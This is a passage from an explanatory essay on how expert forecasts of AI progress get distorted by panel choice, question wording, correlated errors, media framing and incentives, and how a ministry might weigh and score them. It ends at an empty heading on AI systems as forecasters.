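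But experts could have made the same mistakes even if nobody had hyped AI. Todd attributes his own errors to two causes unrelated to hype. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure the faster pace would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misjudged how test scores grow. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will predict a score of 10% two years after the 2% result. But if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32% by then. Relying on out-of-date papers would add to the error.

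LEAP could help separate these explanations because it asks participants to explain their forecasts, and its first three surveys collected 1.7 million words of these explanations. Researchers could compare experts who mentioned hype as a reason for caution with others who knew as much about AI but didn't mention it. If those who mentioned hype consistently gave lower forecasts and were less accurate, overcorrection would be a likely cause.

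## How do distorted views enter technology assessments and policy?

A health minister will read a page or two by a civil servant rather than 1.7 million words of experts' explanations. Before Marta's 40% can reach that page, someone has to choose her for a panel, word a question, combine her answer with other people's and summarise the result, which a newspaper may also report. Anyone involved can distort an honest forecast or improve a poor one, for instance by balancing a grant holder's optimism with a colleague's doubts.

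### Choosing the panel

Karlheinz Steinmüller, a consultant at the German company Z_punkt, has a set of slides on how to manipulate a Delphi survey. His suggestions include inviting only experts whose opinions the organiser already knows and offering incentives that attract some kinds of expert more than others. An organiser can easily do the first by accident, for example by inviting people he met at last year's conference, whose opinions he already roughly knows.

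The choice of experts can greatly change a panel's forecast. AI Impacts compared groups within an older collection of AI predictions and found that people working on AGI were typically about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers. If the two groups' average dates were 2040 and 2060, a panel drawn equally from both would average 2050, and inviting only one group would move that average ten years earlier or later. AI Impacts could not tell how much of the gap was bias, because people who work on AGI may also know more about it.

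Experts' forecasts also vary by region. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. A panel from one continent might therefore give a different date from one with members from every continent. The United Nations has tried to avoid this problem with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose members come from countries as different as Burkina Faso, Finland and Pakistan. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

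The UN panel's preliminary report lists each member's country, which helps readers who worry that rich countries dominate the subject. To judge whether money might influence the panel, readers would also need to know which members own shares in an AI company or run a laboratory on grants from one.

### Wording the question

One of the bad questions in Steinmüller's slides asks experts to assess the statement that Germans will be much healthier in 2030 because an unconditional basic income will let them eat well. An expert who expects better health but no basic income has no good way to answer. The health ministry could make the same mistake by asking whether AI will "cut waiting times by reading routine scans by 2035". An expert who thinks AI will read the scans, but that waiting times depend on a shortage of nurses, might say no. The ministry would then wrongly record that the expert doubts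 AI will read the scans.

*Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* lists framing and anchoring among the biases that affect experts' first answers. Framing is the effect of a question's wording, and anchoring is the influence of a number that people have just seen, such as the 2035 in the ministry's question. An expert with no firm view may start from 2035 and adjust by a few years, but would have started from a different year if the form had mentioned 2050.

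Even careful survey organisers can't avoid influencing answers by how they ask a question, but they can measure the effect. When Grace and colleagues asked in several ways about the risk of human extinction or something equally bad, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the question. A journalist could honestly write either that most AI researchers see a serious risk of catastrophe or that most do not.

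The way experts are questioned can also affect their answers. Experts on energy technology have expressed more uncertainty about future costs, and given more optimistic best-case estimates, in face-to-face interviews than in postal or online surveys.

### Do specialists expect too much?

People tend to expect what they want. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants gave desirable events higher probabilities than neutral ones, and undesirable events lower probabilities. The bias shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear. The participants had no personal control over the events, as a comment on the foresight blog Andy Hinesight points out, so the bias wasn't simply confidence in their own plans.

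On a panel about AI in radiology, hospital managers might want the technology and radiologists might dread it, so their biases would partly cancel. Ecken and colleagues worry more about panels whose members all want the same thing. AI researchers may be such a group, since 68% of those in the 2023 survey thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. If hope had dominated their forecasts, the dates should have been too early. But the dates for mathematics were decades too late, so either the bias was small or something else outweighed it.

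Organisers can look for the bias by asking each expert how desirable an event is as well as how likely. Ecken and colleagues use the answers to adjust the probabilities. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* reports that applying their method was laborious and recommends simpler checks, such as testing whether the two ratings are correlated. However, a correlation would not prove wishful thinking. A doctor who has watched a program find tumours that her colleagues missed has good reason to rate its adoption as both desirable and likely, and adjusting her estimate might remove some of what she knows.

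Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found that experts who rated their own expertise highest were the most optimistic. Among these experts, the bias was stronger in business than in universities or government, and those in business were the most hopeful about whether an innovation would arrive, how novel it was, and whether their country could lead in exploiting it. Tichy concluded that panels should mix experts with different levels of expertise and different employers, and not rely on the top specialists.

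Tichy's finding can be true alongside the certainty trough, in which a technology's makers doubt it more than people one step away do, even though they seem to conflict. Tichy's finding is about optimism, and someone can be optimistic about a technology without being certain. For example, an engineer might expect AI to read routine scans by 2032 but not be surprised by any date from 2028 to 2050, while her manager expects it in 2036 and is sure it will be within a year of that. The engineer is more optimistic but less certain, which fits both theories. A survey that collects only a single date from each expert can't test the trough.

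Some evidence for the trough comes from outside AI. Academics forecasting the cost of energy technologies have given less confident answers than experts from companies and governments. But company engineers also make the technology, so this finding fits the trough only loosely. Self-rated expertise is also a poor measure of how close people are to the work, because it partly reflects how highly they think of themselves.

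Tichy's result does not justify correcting every specialist's forecast downwards, because specialists who are more hopeful than other experts may also be closer to the truth. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts were both more hopeful about AI than the superforecasters and more accurate.

### What happens between the rounds

Experts can learn from each other in the later rounds of a Delphi survey, which should improve their answers, and on the whole it seems to. In 12 of 16 published comparisons, Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of answers from people who had not interacted. They were less accurate in two and equally accurate in two.

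But the group's answer can also change for reasons unrelated to learning. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* (2001) examined Delphi '98, a German government survey on more than 1,000 possible developments in 12 fields of science and technology. In most fields, people with less expertise were more likely to drop out before the second round. Among those who stayed, people with more expertise were less willing to move towards the average.

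Suppose a panel has 40 specialists who on average expect AI to read routine scans by 2035, and 60 other members who on average expect it by 2045. The overall average is 2041. If 36 specialists but only 30 of the others return for the second round, the average falls to between 2039 and 2040, although nobody has changed their mind. If the remaining 30 non-specialists then move towards the average while the specialists keep their estimates, the average falls further. The organisers might report that the experts had converged on an earlier date after discussion.

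Whether this makes the forecast worse depends on why the specialists don't change their minds. They may know something the others don't, or they may have more to lose by admitting a mistake.

### Why a thousand experts can be wrong together

Organisers usually combine experts' answers into an average or a median. A large panel makes the result more reliable when mistakes differ from person to person, because they tend to cancel out. If one expert's date is ten years too early and another's is ten years too late, the average is right. Adding more experts doesn't remove shared error, a mistake that many experts make in the same direction.

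A standard formula shows how little a large panel can help. Let σ be the typical size of one expert's error, measured as a standard deviation, and let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors. A correlation of 0 means that one expert's mistake gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same mistake. With n experts, the sum of their errors has a variance made up of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of experts. The average divides the sum by n, so its variance is the total divided by n², which comes to

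σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. The table shows the typical error of the average when a single expert is typically off by ten years.

| Number of experts | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 6.1 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 5.5 years |
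| 1,000 | 0.3 years | 5.5 years |

If the errors in experts' forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the average of a thousand forecasts is barely more accurate than the average of three independent ones. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but AI researchers' errors are probably correlated to some degree, because they read the same papers, go to the same conferences and see the same demonstrations.

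An official can't detect a shared error from how much the panel's members disagree, because the error moves all their answers by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. In this example, the experts' dates would still have a standard deviation of about 8.4 years, and that figure would be the same if they all added 20 years to their answers. The official might mistake this wide spread for a sign that the experts had thought independently.

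The formula assumes that the experts' forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. If the experts share a bias, the average keeps all of it. Suppose they all judge AI by papers about old models, and this shifts every forecast eight years later. This bias and the correlated errors together would give the average a typical error of 9.7 years. A thousand experts with this bias would be hardly more accurate than one expert without it.

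A median protects the result from a few eccentric answers, but not from a bias that the typical expert shares. A margin of error doesn't help either, because it describes only how precisely the survey measured the average researcher's opinion, which may still be far from the truth. Grace and colleagues explain that their 2023 margin was narrower than the one for 2022 because they had asked more people, not because researchers had come to agree.

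Pooling forecasts can also hide disagreement. If half a panel expects 2030 because it thinks current methods are nearly sufficient, and the other half expects 2070 because it thinks those methods will never be enough, the average is 2050, which nobody on the panel expects. The ministry would do better to learn about the disagreement and watch for evidence about who is right.

### What the summary leaves out

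The 2023 survey is best known for its forecast of a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047. It also gave a 10% chance by 2027. A ministry planning for 2038 should consider the chance of an early arrival as well as the 2047 midpoint, just as a town plans for floods that it doesn't expect in a typical year.

An adviser who wants urgent action could quote the survey's 10% chance by 2027, while one who wants to wait could quote its 2116 date for all occupations. Both quotations would be accurate, and a minister who saw only one briefing would have no reason to suspect that the survey also contained the other figure.

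Clients can also edit a forecast directly. Andy Hines, a consultant who runs the blog Andy Hinesight, writes that clients have often asked his team to remove forecasts they considered too negative, and that those forecasts have often come true. He gives no count, and he benefits from telling stories in which the consultant was right. Still, readers of the published report would not know that anything had been removed, so experts who had given a balanced warning would seem optimistic.

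### Stanford's AI100 report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a useful case because it repeats the same assessment every five years. It grew out of a panel on the long-term future of AI that AAAI convened in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, proposed extending the idea over a century, and Stanford University accepted in 2014. A standing committee from computer science, sociology, economics and other fields sets the questions and recruits a study panel for each report, made up of "researchers who build AI systems or study their societal effects".

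Researchers on the AI100 panel who build AI benefit if others think it works, and those who study its effects benefit if others think the effects are large. Neither group has to run an organization that uses AI, such as a hospital, so the panel is probably better placed to forecast capability than deployment. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which administers the study, has been fairly open about this closeness to the field. It called the standing committee "AI insiders" in an earlier notice, though the term on AI100's own page is now "AI experts".

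The third report came out on 10 November 2026, under the title *AI Goes Mainstream*. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the panel. It answers 12 standing questions and adds two longer studies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a notice for a talk by Wooldridge, the talk would end with the predictions of the 2021 panel and ask why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. (The transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models.)

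That admission is striking because few assessments publicly revisit their predecessors' mistakes. The 2021 panel's members seem to have shared the error, so adding 50 more people who had the same training and had read the same papers would probably not have fixed it. People who worry about hype seldom look for underestimates like this one.

The idw press release *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026) sets out the new report's 12 key statements in German. The first is that scaling enabled the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but is reaching limits in data and computing resources. Developers are therefore turning to reasoning models and to using more computing power while a model works on its answer, which the panel described as a change of method and not as the end of progress.

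Much of this did not reach readers. Constantin (2026) covered the release in *Stanford AI100 report*, an article for the technology news site The Next Web. Its headline quotes the phrase "is not yet paying its way", and the title that search engines pick up is "Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road". Stanford's own article on the report, which Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* links to, came out the same day under the heading *The World Has Changed*. An official who saw only The Next Web's headline and search title would expect AI to slow down, while one who saw only Stanford's heading would expect the opposite.

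The key statements also lose detail. The second warns that fields whose members think they are immune to AI will probably see fundamental change soon. It gives no date, field or numerical probability, so nobody will be able to check in 2031 whether it was right. The twelve agreed statements also give little idea of who disagreed. The panel evidently knew of disagreements, since the notice for Wooldridge's talk calls the evidence on AI's effects on work "contested". A minister deciding how many radiologists to train would want to know what each side thinks.

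### Newspapers and their sources

Newspapers can affect a forecast by choosing whom to quote. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. They recorded whether each article emphasised AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it quoted had a stake in the system under discussion. A university scientist describing her own program counted as having a stake, even if she had nothing to sell.

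Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with an investment in the system, 37 (71%) were mainly positive. The share was 46% among articles that also quoted others, and 12% (five of 41) among articles that quoted nobody with such an investment. Articles that quoted only invested people were also almost four times as likely as those that quoted none to suggest that the future would be better than the present.

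These differences are large, but the sources may not have caused all of them. A journalist who covers a product launch will quote the company, while one who investigates a biased hiring program may get no reply from its makers. The topic would then determine both the sources and the tone. The newspaper matters too. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38% of those in *The New York Times* still emphasised costs, because its reporters added their own criticism, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

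About three quarters of the 208 articles quoted someone from a business, while only eight quoted an activist. Vicsek and colleagues note that this agrees with 2018 research by Brennen and others, published by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which also found business people among the most-quoted sources.

The papers nevertheless contained little hype. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor the language of disappointment, though disappointment was more common than promises. More than half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. Only five mentioned fears of mass job losses, and the term "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared. Any hype was usually a sentence or two from someone in the industry.

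This caution came shortly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the first half of that year, *The Wall Street Journal* reported researchers as saying that it was "now time to reset expectations". The articles were often right about the products they covered, such as IBM's Watson, which had fallen far short of its publicity. But a minister who relied on three of America's most respected newspapers for her view of AI would have been poorly prepared for the next four years. The sample covers a single year when interest was low, so it can't show how the same papers wrote during the boom that followed.

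### Industry analysts and claims that come back

Analysts at firms such as Gartner assess the promises companies make about new technologies. Companies employ "analyst relations" staff to deal with them, and much of the persuasion takes place in private briefings. Pollock and Williams, who observed the industry for years, found that technology buyers still rely heavily on products such as the hype cycle chart, even though they could now count web searches and news stories themselves. Analysts add information that these counts lack, because they question sellers and hear from disappointed customers. But buyers see a technology's final position on the chart without the arguments behind it.

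Researchers can then treat an analyst's judgement as evidence. The AAAI report's chapter on hype uses Gartner's curve to describe AI's past, but Gartner's analysts had drawn such curves partly from what people in AI told them. A reader of both the chart and the chapter might think AI researchers had independently confirmed the analysts' model.

Later reports repeat survey results in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 review, repeats the 2047 date and reports the LEAP panel's view that AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century". A review is meant to collect existing forecasts, so an official who reads the survey, the panel's report and the review has seen two sets of forecasts, not three.

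Marta could end up citing her own promise without recognizing it. A newspaper prints her promise of a working system by 2030. An analyst counts the article as a sign of progress, and a start-up puts the analyst's chart in its brochure. Two years later, Marta cites the brochure in a grant application to show that industry also expects results by 2030. Nobody has lied, and each person has a source. In the formula, these four sources would have a correlation close to 1, so together they would provide little more evidence than Marta's original remark.

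### What each mistake costs

Forecasts for policy can predict developments that don't happen and miss others that do. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) found both errors when they compared a foresight exercise on medical devices with what had happened five years later, in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*. They attribute both to cognitive and motivational biases, which they trace to experts' difficulty in thinking consistently about functions. For example, a panel that thinks about better X-ray machines may overlook a blood test that does the same job.

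Expecting too much of AI wastes money and attention. A government may subsidise products that never work, or spend a year writing rules for them. The AI100 panel describes investment in AI infrastructure as unprecedented in size and speed, and says it is raising fears of a financial bubble. If the returns don't come, pension funds will bear some of the loss.

Expecting too little of AI leaves people unprepared. The AI100 panel also says that AI-made images, audio and video have ended a century-old assumption that recordings are trustworthy evidence, and that military AI has gone from speculation to use in active conflicts. A court that waited for certainty before revising its rules on video evidence would now be hearing cases under the old rules. This kind of harm is easy to miss in advance because budgets don't show the preparations that nobody made.

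Overestimating AI and underestimating it rarely do equal harm. Suppose a health ministry is considering whether to halve its intake of trainee radiologists. If it keeps the full intake and AI takes over routine scans, it wastes some training, which we can count as one unit of harm. If it halves the intake and AI doesn't take over, patients wait years for a diagnosis, which we can count as three units. If p is the probability that AI takes over, the ministry should halve the intake only when the expected harm from keeping it, p × 1, is greater than the expected harm from halving it, (1 − p) × 3. That requires p to be above 75%.

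On these figures, hype that raised the panel's estimate from 40% to 60%, as it did Marta's, would do no harm, because the ministry would keep the full intake either way. Excessive caution that lowered the estimate from 80% to 60% would lead to the wrong decision. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%, and the hype, rather than the caution, would lead to the wrong decision.

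## How should expert views be gathered and read?

The health ministry should halve its intake of trainee radiologists only if the chance that AI takes over routine scans is above 75%, so somebody has to estimate that chance. Some social scientists think asking AI researchers to do it is a mistake.

### The dispute over probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts surveys treat researchers as people with "privileged access to relevant knowledge" and ask them to predict the future. In their view, the answers reveal little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ. The questions also fix the subject in advance, so a researcher who mainly fears that a few companies will control AI can't say so when asked for the probability of human extinction. When O'Donovan and colleagues let researchers name their greatest worry, only about 3% of the answers concerned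 extinction or a similar catastrophe.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She mainly argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it already involves guessing how much good and harm it will do. She would rather they used the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She doesn't think the forecasts are very reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that may justify closer study. The surveys can still correct false beliefs about the field, such as the once-common claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction. In every one of her surveys, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5% or more.

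The 3% and the 5% don't conflict, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues infer from the 3% that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. A question about people's single greatest worry is weak evidence for that, especially as half of the same respondents called AGI inevitable.

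The complaint about hidden uncertainty applies more to how people report the forecasts than to the questions experts are asked. A researcher who spreads her probabilities over 50 years shows a great deal of uncertainty, but readers don't see it when a newspaper prints only the middle date.

Grace also argues that her surveys do more to reach typical researchers. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first offered payment to 1,003 researchers and nothing to another 1,003, then decided from the response rates to pay everyone. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction, the same as the whole sample, so safety campaigners can't have produced that result.

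Grace contrasts her survey's 15% response rate with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues, but her figure includes everyone who answered at least one question. If we count only people who finished, the rates were about 14% and 5%. Her survey still had the higher response rate, but most of the researchers invited to each survey didn't respond.

The ministry could use both methods. An open question might bring up something the official hadn't considered, such as who is legally responsible when a program misses a tumour. But to decide how many radiologists to train, he needs forecasts that he can compare with his 75% threshold and check later.

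### Questions that events can settle

The question of whether AI will "transform radiology" is too vague for any answer to be proved wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* argues that public debate about AI rarely leads to precise forecasts that could turn out false. The ministry could instead ask experts how likely it is that, by the end of 2032, the national regulator will have approved a system to report on routine adult chest X-rays with no radiologist checking its work. Two experts who have argued for years about "transformation" might give the same probability, such as 60%.

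Such questions are hard to write, as with LEAP's three scenarios for 2030. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the "slow" scenario had AI handling about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. No scenario had AI barely improving, so the choices might have nudged people towards expecting rapid progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, and that more scenarios would have made the survey more tiring. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. But if experts can't agree on whether a scenario has already happened, they will probably still disagree in 2030.

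Questions with clear answers may also be unimportant. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, warns in *Not So Fast* that forecasting can become a "parlor game" unless the questions come from people with decisions to make. The ministry wants to know about 2038, but it can't wait until then to learn whom to trust. It can ask about earlier steps, such as whether a hospital trial will succeed by 2028, but an expert could be right about the trial and wrong about what hospitals do ten years later.

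### Rewarding honest answers

Once a question has a clear answer, the ministry can score the forecasts. The usual method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Marta, the researcher who privately gives her scan-reading system a 40% chance by 2030, is deciding what to tell the ministry.

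| What Marta says | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The last column uses her own 40% belief. For example, the average for saying 60% is 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.28. In general, if she believes p and says q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when she says what she believes.

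Many simpler rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, Marta would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 40% and 0.40 for saying 0%, so she would do best by claiming to be certain that the system will fail.

Even a good scoring rule works only if Marta cares about her score. Saying 60% instead of 40% worsens it by only 0.04 points on average, which matters far less than a grant. The ministry should therefore also keep her forecast confidential from funders. A prize for first place would weaken the incentive to be honest, because someone with a hundred rivals may be more likely to win by giving extreme answers. And if a year of promoting her project has already moved Marta's private estimate to 60%, the rule will only encourage her to report that 60%.

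Scores for distant events arrive too late to motivate forecasters. LEAP handles vague or distant outcomes partly by asking its members to predict how the panel will later judge events. This lets the organisers reward answers to questions that no official statistic could settle, but an expert can then score well by predicting her colleagues' mistakes.

### How much should a good record count?

The case for using track records began with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock collected political and economic predictions from experts and found that they were barely better than chance. He later identified the superforecasters, who did much better. A panel can use such records by giving more weight to members who have predicted well. If one member says 40% and another with a better record says 70%, counting the second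 member twice gives an average of 60% instead of 55%.

A short forecasting record mostly reflects luck. If 100 people each toss a coin to answer five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right. We therefore can't learn much about any one forecaster from the five settled predictions on AI Forecast Ledger.

A good forecasting record in one subject may not carry over to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the following five years. The forecast's technical predictions mostly held up, including the development of chatbots into agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Nardo thinks successful AI forecasters have mainly taken steady growth curves seriously, even when the curves implied something that sounded like science fiction. Politics and hospital purchasing have few such curves. The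 ministry should therefore look for people with good records on medical regulation as well as people who have predicted AI's test scores.

### Splitting and rewording the question

The ministry will learn more if it asks about capability and deployment separately. Suppose it asks for the chance that AI can read routine scans as reliably as a specialist by 2032 and, if so, the chance that most hospitals will let it work unsupervised by 2038. One expert answers 70% and 50%, and another answers 50% and 70%. Both give the whole sequence a 35% chance, so a single question about it would hide their disagreement. If a system reaches that standard in 2031, the first expert's forecast for the whole sequence should rise to 50% and the second's to 70%.

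AI Impacts and LEAP tell respondents to ignore adoption, but that may not be enough if respondents have strong doubts about adoption and nowhere else to express them. A separate question about adoption gives them a place to express those doubts.

Wording can matter just as much. Grace's team asks volunteers to think aloud as they answer draft questions, which shows how they interpret the words. The team then assigns different wordings to survey respondents at random, so a large gap between the groups must come mostly from the wording. These comparisons show that asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" can make the forecast date almost 70 years later.

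Bouchard points to an even larger effect in an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds as "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. Grace thinks it is too early to draw conclusions from one such result, and doubts that someone who means a tiny fraction of 1% would write 5% rather than 0% or 1%. The effect is probably much smaller for events that are neither very likely nor very unlikely, such as AI reading scans, but the ministry would have to test that.

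Asking a question in several wordings shows how firmly experts hold an opinion, but not whether the opinion is right. It also requires many respondents. With a panel of 12, the ministry would do better to give everyone both versions a few weeks apart and ask them to explain any contradiction between their answers.

### Who is answering, and who is asking?

A panel's report should show results by employer and by financial stake. Suppose 24 experts give an average forecast of 55%, but the eight who own shares in AI companies average 75% and the other 16 average 45%. A minister who sees only the 55% won't know that the panel is divided. The breakdown doesn't show whether the shareholders are biased or better informed, but it gives her a reason to find out.

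An expert's employer is a poor guide to their stake in AI. A professor may own part of a start-up, and a company engineer may have sold all her shares. Experts should therefore declare shares, grants and consulting work, along with any book or campaign that commits them to a position. On a small panel, publishing these declarations could reveal who gave which answer, so the organisers may have to publish only broad categories.

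The organisers' interests matter too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. The survey found that 97.6% expected AI to bring it forward, but this figure doesn't distinguish someone who expects to save five months from someone who expects to save five years. The article notes that the survey measured expectations, not whether AI has sped up any research.

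Grace has answered similar suspicions about her own funders. She says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents. Readers can judge the work for themselves, because AI Impacts publishes its questions and anonymous answers.

### What is interested testimony worth?

Once the ministry knows an expert's stake, it still has to decide how much to believe her. Ignoring her altogether, or assuming the opposite of what she says, would usually be a mistake.

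Suppose the official initially thinks a particular scan-reading project has a 30% chance of success. The company's chief scientist then predicts that it will succeed. Given her stake, he thinks there is a 90% chance she would say this if the project were going to succeed, and a 60% chance if it were going to fail. Out of 100 such projects, 30 would succeed, and she would have predicted success for 27 of them. She would also have predicted success for 42 of the 70 that failed. Her prediction would be right in 27 of 69 cases, so his estimate should rise from 30% to 39%.

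Now suppose the speaker has no stake and would predict success for only 20% of the projects that fail. She would predict success for the same 27 successful projects but for only 14 failures. Her predictions of success would be right in 27 cases out of 41, so his belief should rise to 66%.

The chief scientist's stake makes her testimony much weaker evidence of success, but it doesn't turn it into evidence of failure. If she would predict success 90% of the time whatever the truth, the official should ignore her and stay at 30%. Her optimism would be evidence of failure only if she were more likely to express it when the project was failing. That could happen if, for instance, a company promotes a project only when it is running out of money, but the official would need evidence of this.

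Statements against a speaker's interest count for more. If the chief scientist predicts failure, the official's estimate of the chance of success should fall from 30% to about 10%, a much larger change than her optimism could produce. A senior radiologist who dreads being replaced might predict success for only 30% of the projects that succeed and 5% of those that fail. If she says this one will work, the official's estimate should rise from 30% to 72%, higher than if someone with no stake had said the same.

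A second optimistic company scientist, with the same stake but independent evidence, would raise the official's belief from 39% to 49%. If the second scientist is only repeating what the first told her, the official's belief should stay at 39%.

The arithmetic is simple, but the official needs evidence for the 90% and 60%. He could study what people in similar jobs said about earlier projects, including projects that failed with little publicity. If he makes the figures up, they may look precise but only reflect his own prejudice about companies.

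### Why a flat discount for hype goes wrong

Many readers use a simpler rule, such as adding ten years to any date an AI researcher gives, but such rules would have made some forecasts worse. Researchers gave 2054 as the date for solving a famous mathematics problem, and the rule would have moved it to 2064, but AI solved one in 2026. Similarly, a reader who suspected Todd of hype might have halved his FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 from 32% to 16%, but AI had already reached 40% a year earlier.

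The same rule would have helped with Elon Musk's predictions about robotaxis. A single discount can't be right for both cases, because the errors depended on the speaker and the subject.

A better discount is based on past errors. One example is Todd's rule that when company leaders say six months, they mean six to 18, though it still needs testing on new predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did something similar in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* for a scenario they had helped to write, and found that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months.

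Their correction was not very stable. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%. By July 2026, new data had moved their preferred estimate from 65% to about 75%. They also graded their own predictions, although others could check the results because the published predictions were dated and numerical.

Fitting a discount to expert forecasts requires a record of dated forecasts from the same kind of people on the same kind of question. The record has to include forgotten forecasts as well as notorious ones, and forecasts whose dates have passed but which might still come true. The discount must also be able to move dates earlier as well as later, since one fitted to researchers' recent forecasts about mathematics would have moved them earlier.

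Such corrections can work when there is enough data. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes adjusting AI systems' forecasts by comparing their stated probabilities with how often the events happened. For example, if events that a system called 80% likely had happened only 65% of the time, its next 80% forecast would become 65%. The adjustment improved Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, a small but statistically clear gain. Those systems had answered many questions that were soon settled, whereas forecasts about radiology in 2038 can't be checked for years.

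### Checking forecasts against measured trends

Simple extrapolation doesn't depend on a forecaster's stake in the outcome, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament it did as well as the experts. It can also be tested on AI's own progress at forecasting, which the Forecasting Research Institute tracks with ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best language model trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, and that models had improved by 0.015 points over the previous year. Extending that trend suggested that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

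According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a LEAP survey published in February 2026 asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched the score. They haven't yet been shown to beat it, but so far the trend line looks like a better guide than the forecasts of any of the three groups.

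The choice of trend still requires judgement. Metaculus extended its own trend, using simpler AI systems and different questions, and projected that these systems would pass its best human forecasters in June 2027. A trend in test scores also doesn't measure adoption. To track adoption, the ministry could count how many scans hospitals allow software to report unsupervised each year, although a count that is still close to zero provides little trend to extend.

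### Getting opponents to work together

Experts who disagree can also design a test together. Suppose Marta expects AI to match specialists by 2030 and a sceptical colleague doesn't. They agree on 5,000 new scans from hospitals neither has worked with, set a passing score, and write down in advance how a pass or a fail would change each of their forecasts. Neither can then dismiss the result by saying the other rigged the test. If both say that no result would change their minds, the ministry learns that they disagree about something else, perhaps whether hospitals would trust the system.

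Discussion alone may do little to resolve disagreement. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that structured debate in the 2022 tournament hardly brought experts and superforecasters closer together. The median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Most of what they disagreed about wouldn't happen for decades, so neither side could show the other to be wrong. But forecasting may make people less entrenched. Harford describes research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

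Opponents can also improve a study without agreeing on its subject. The first LEAP report was corrected because Bouchard and another critic, who writes as titotal, kept pressing for it. The ministry could get the same benefit by showing its draft questions to an enthusiast and a sceptic before sending them out.

### AI systems as forecasters

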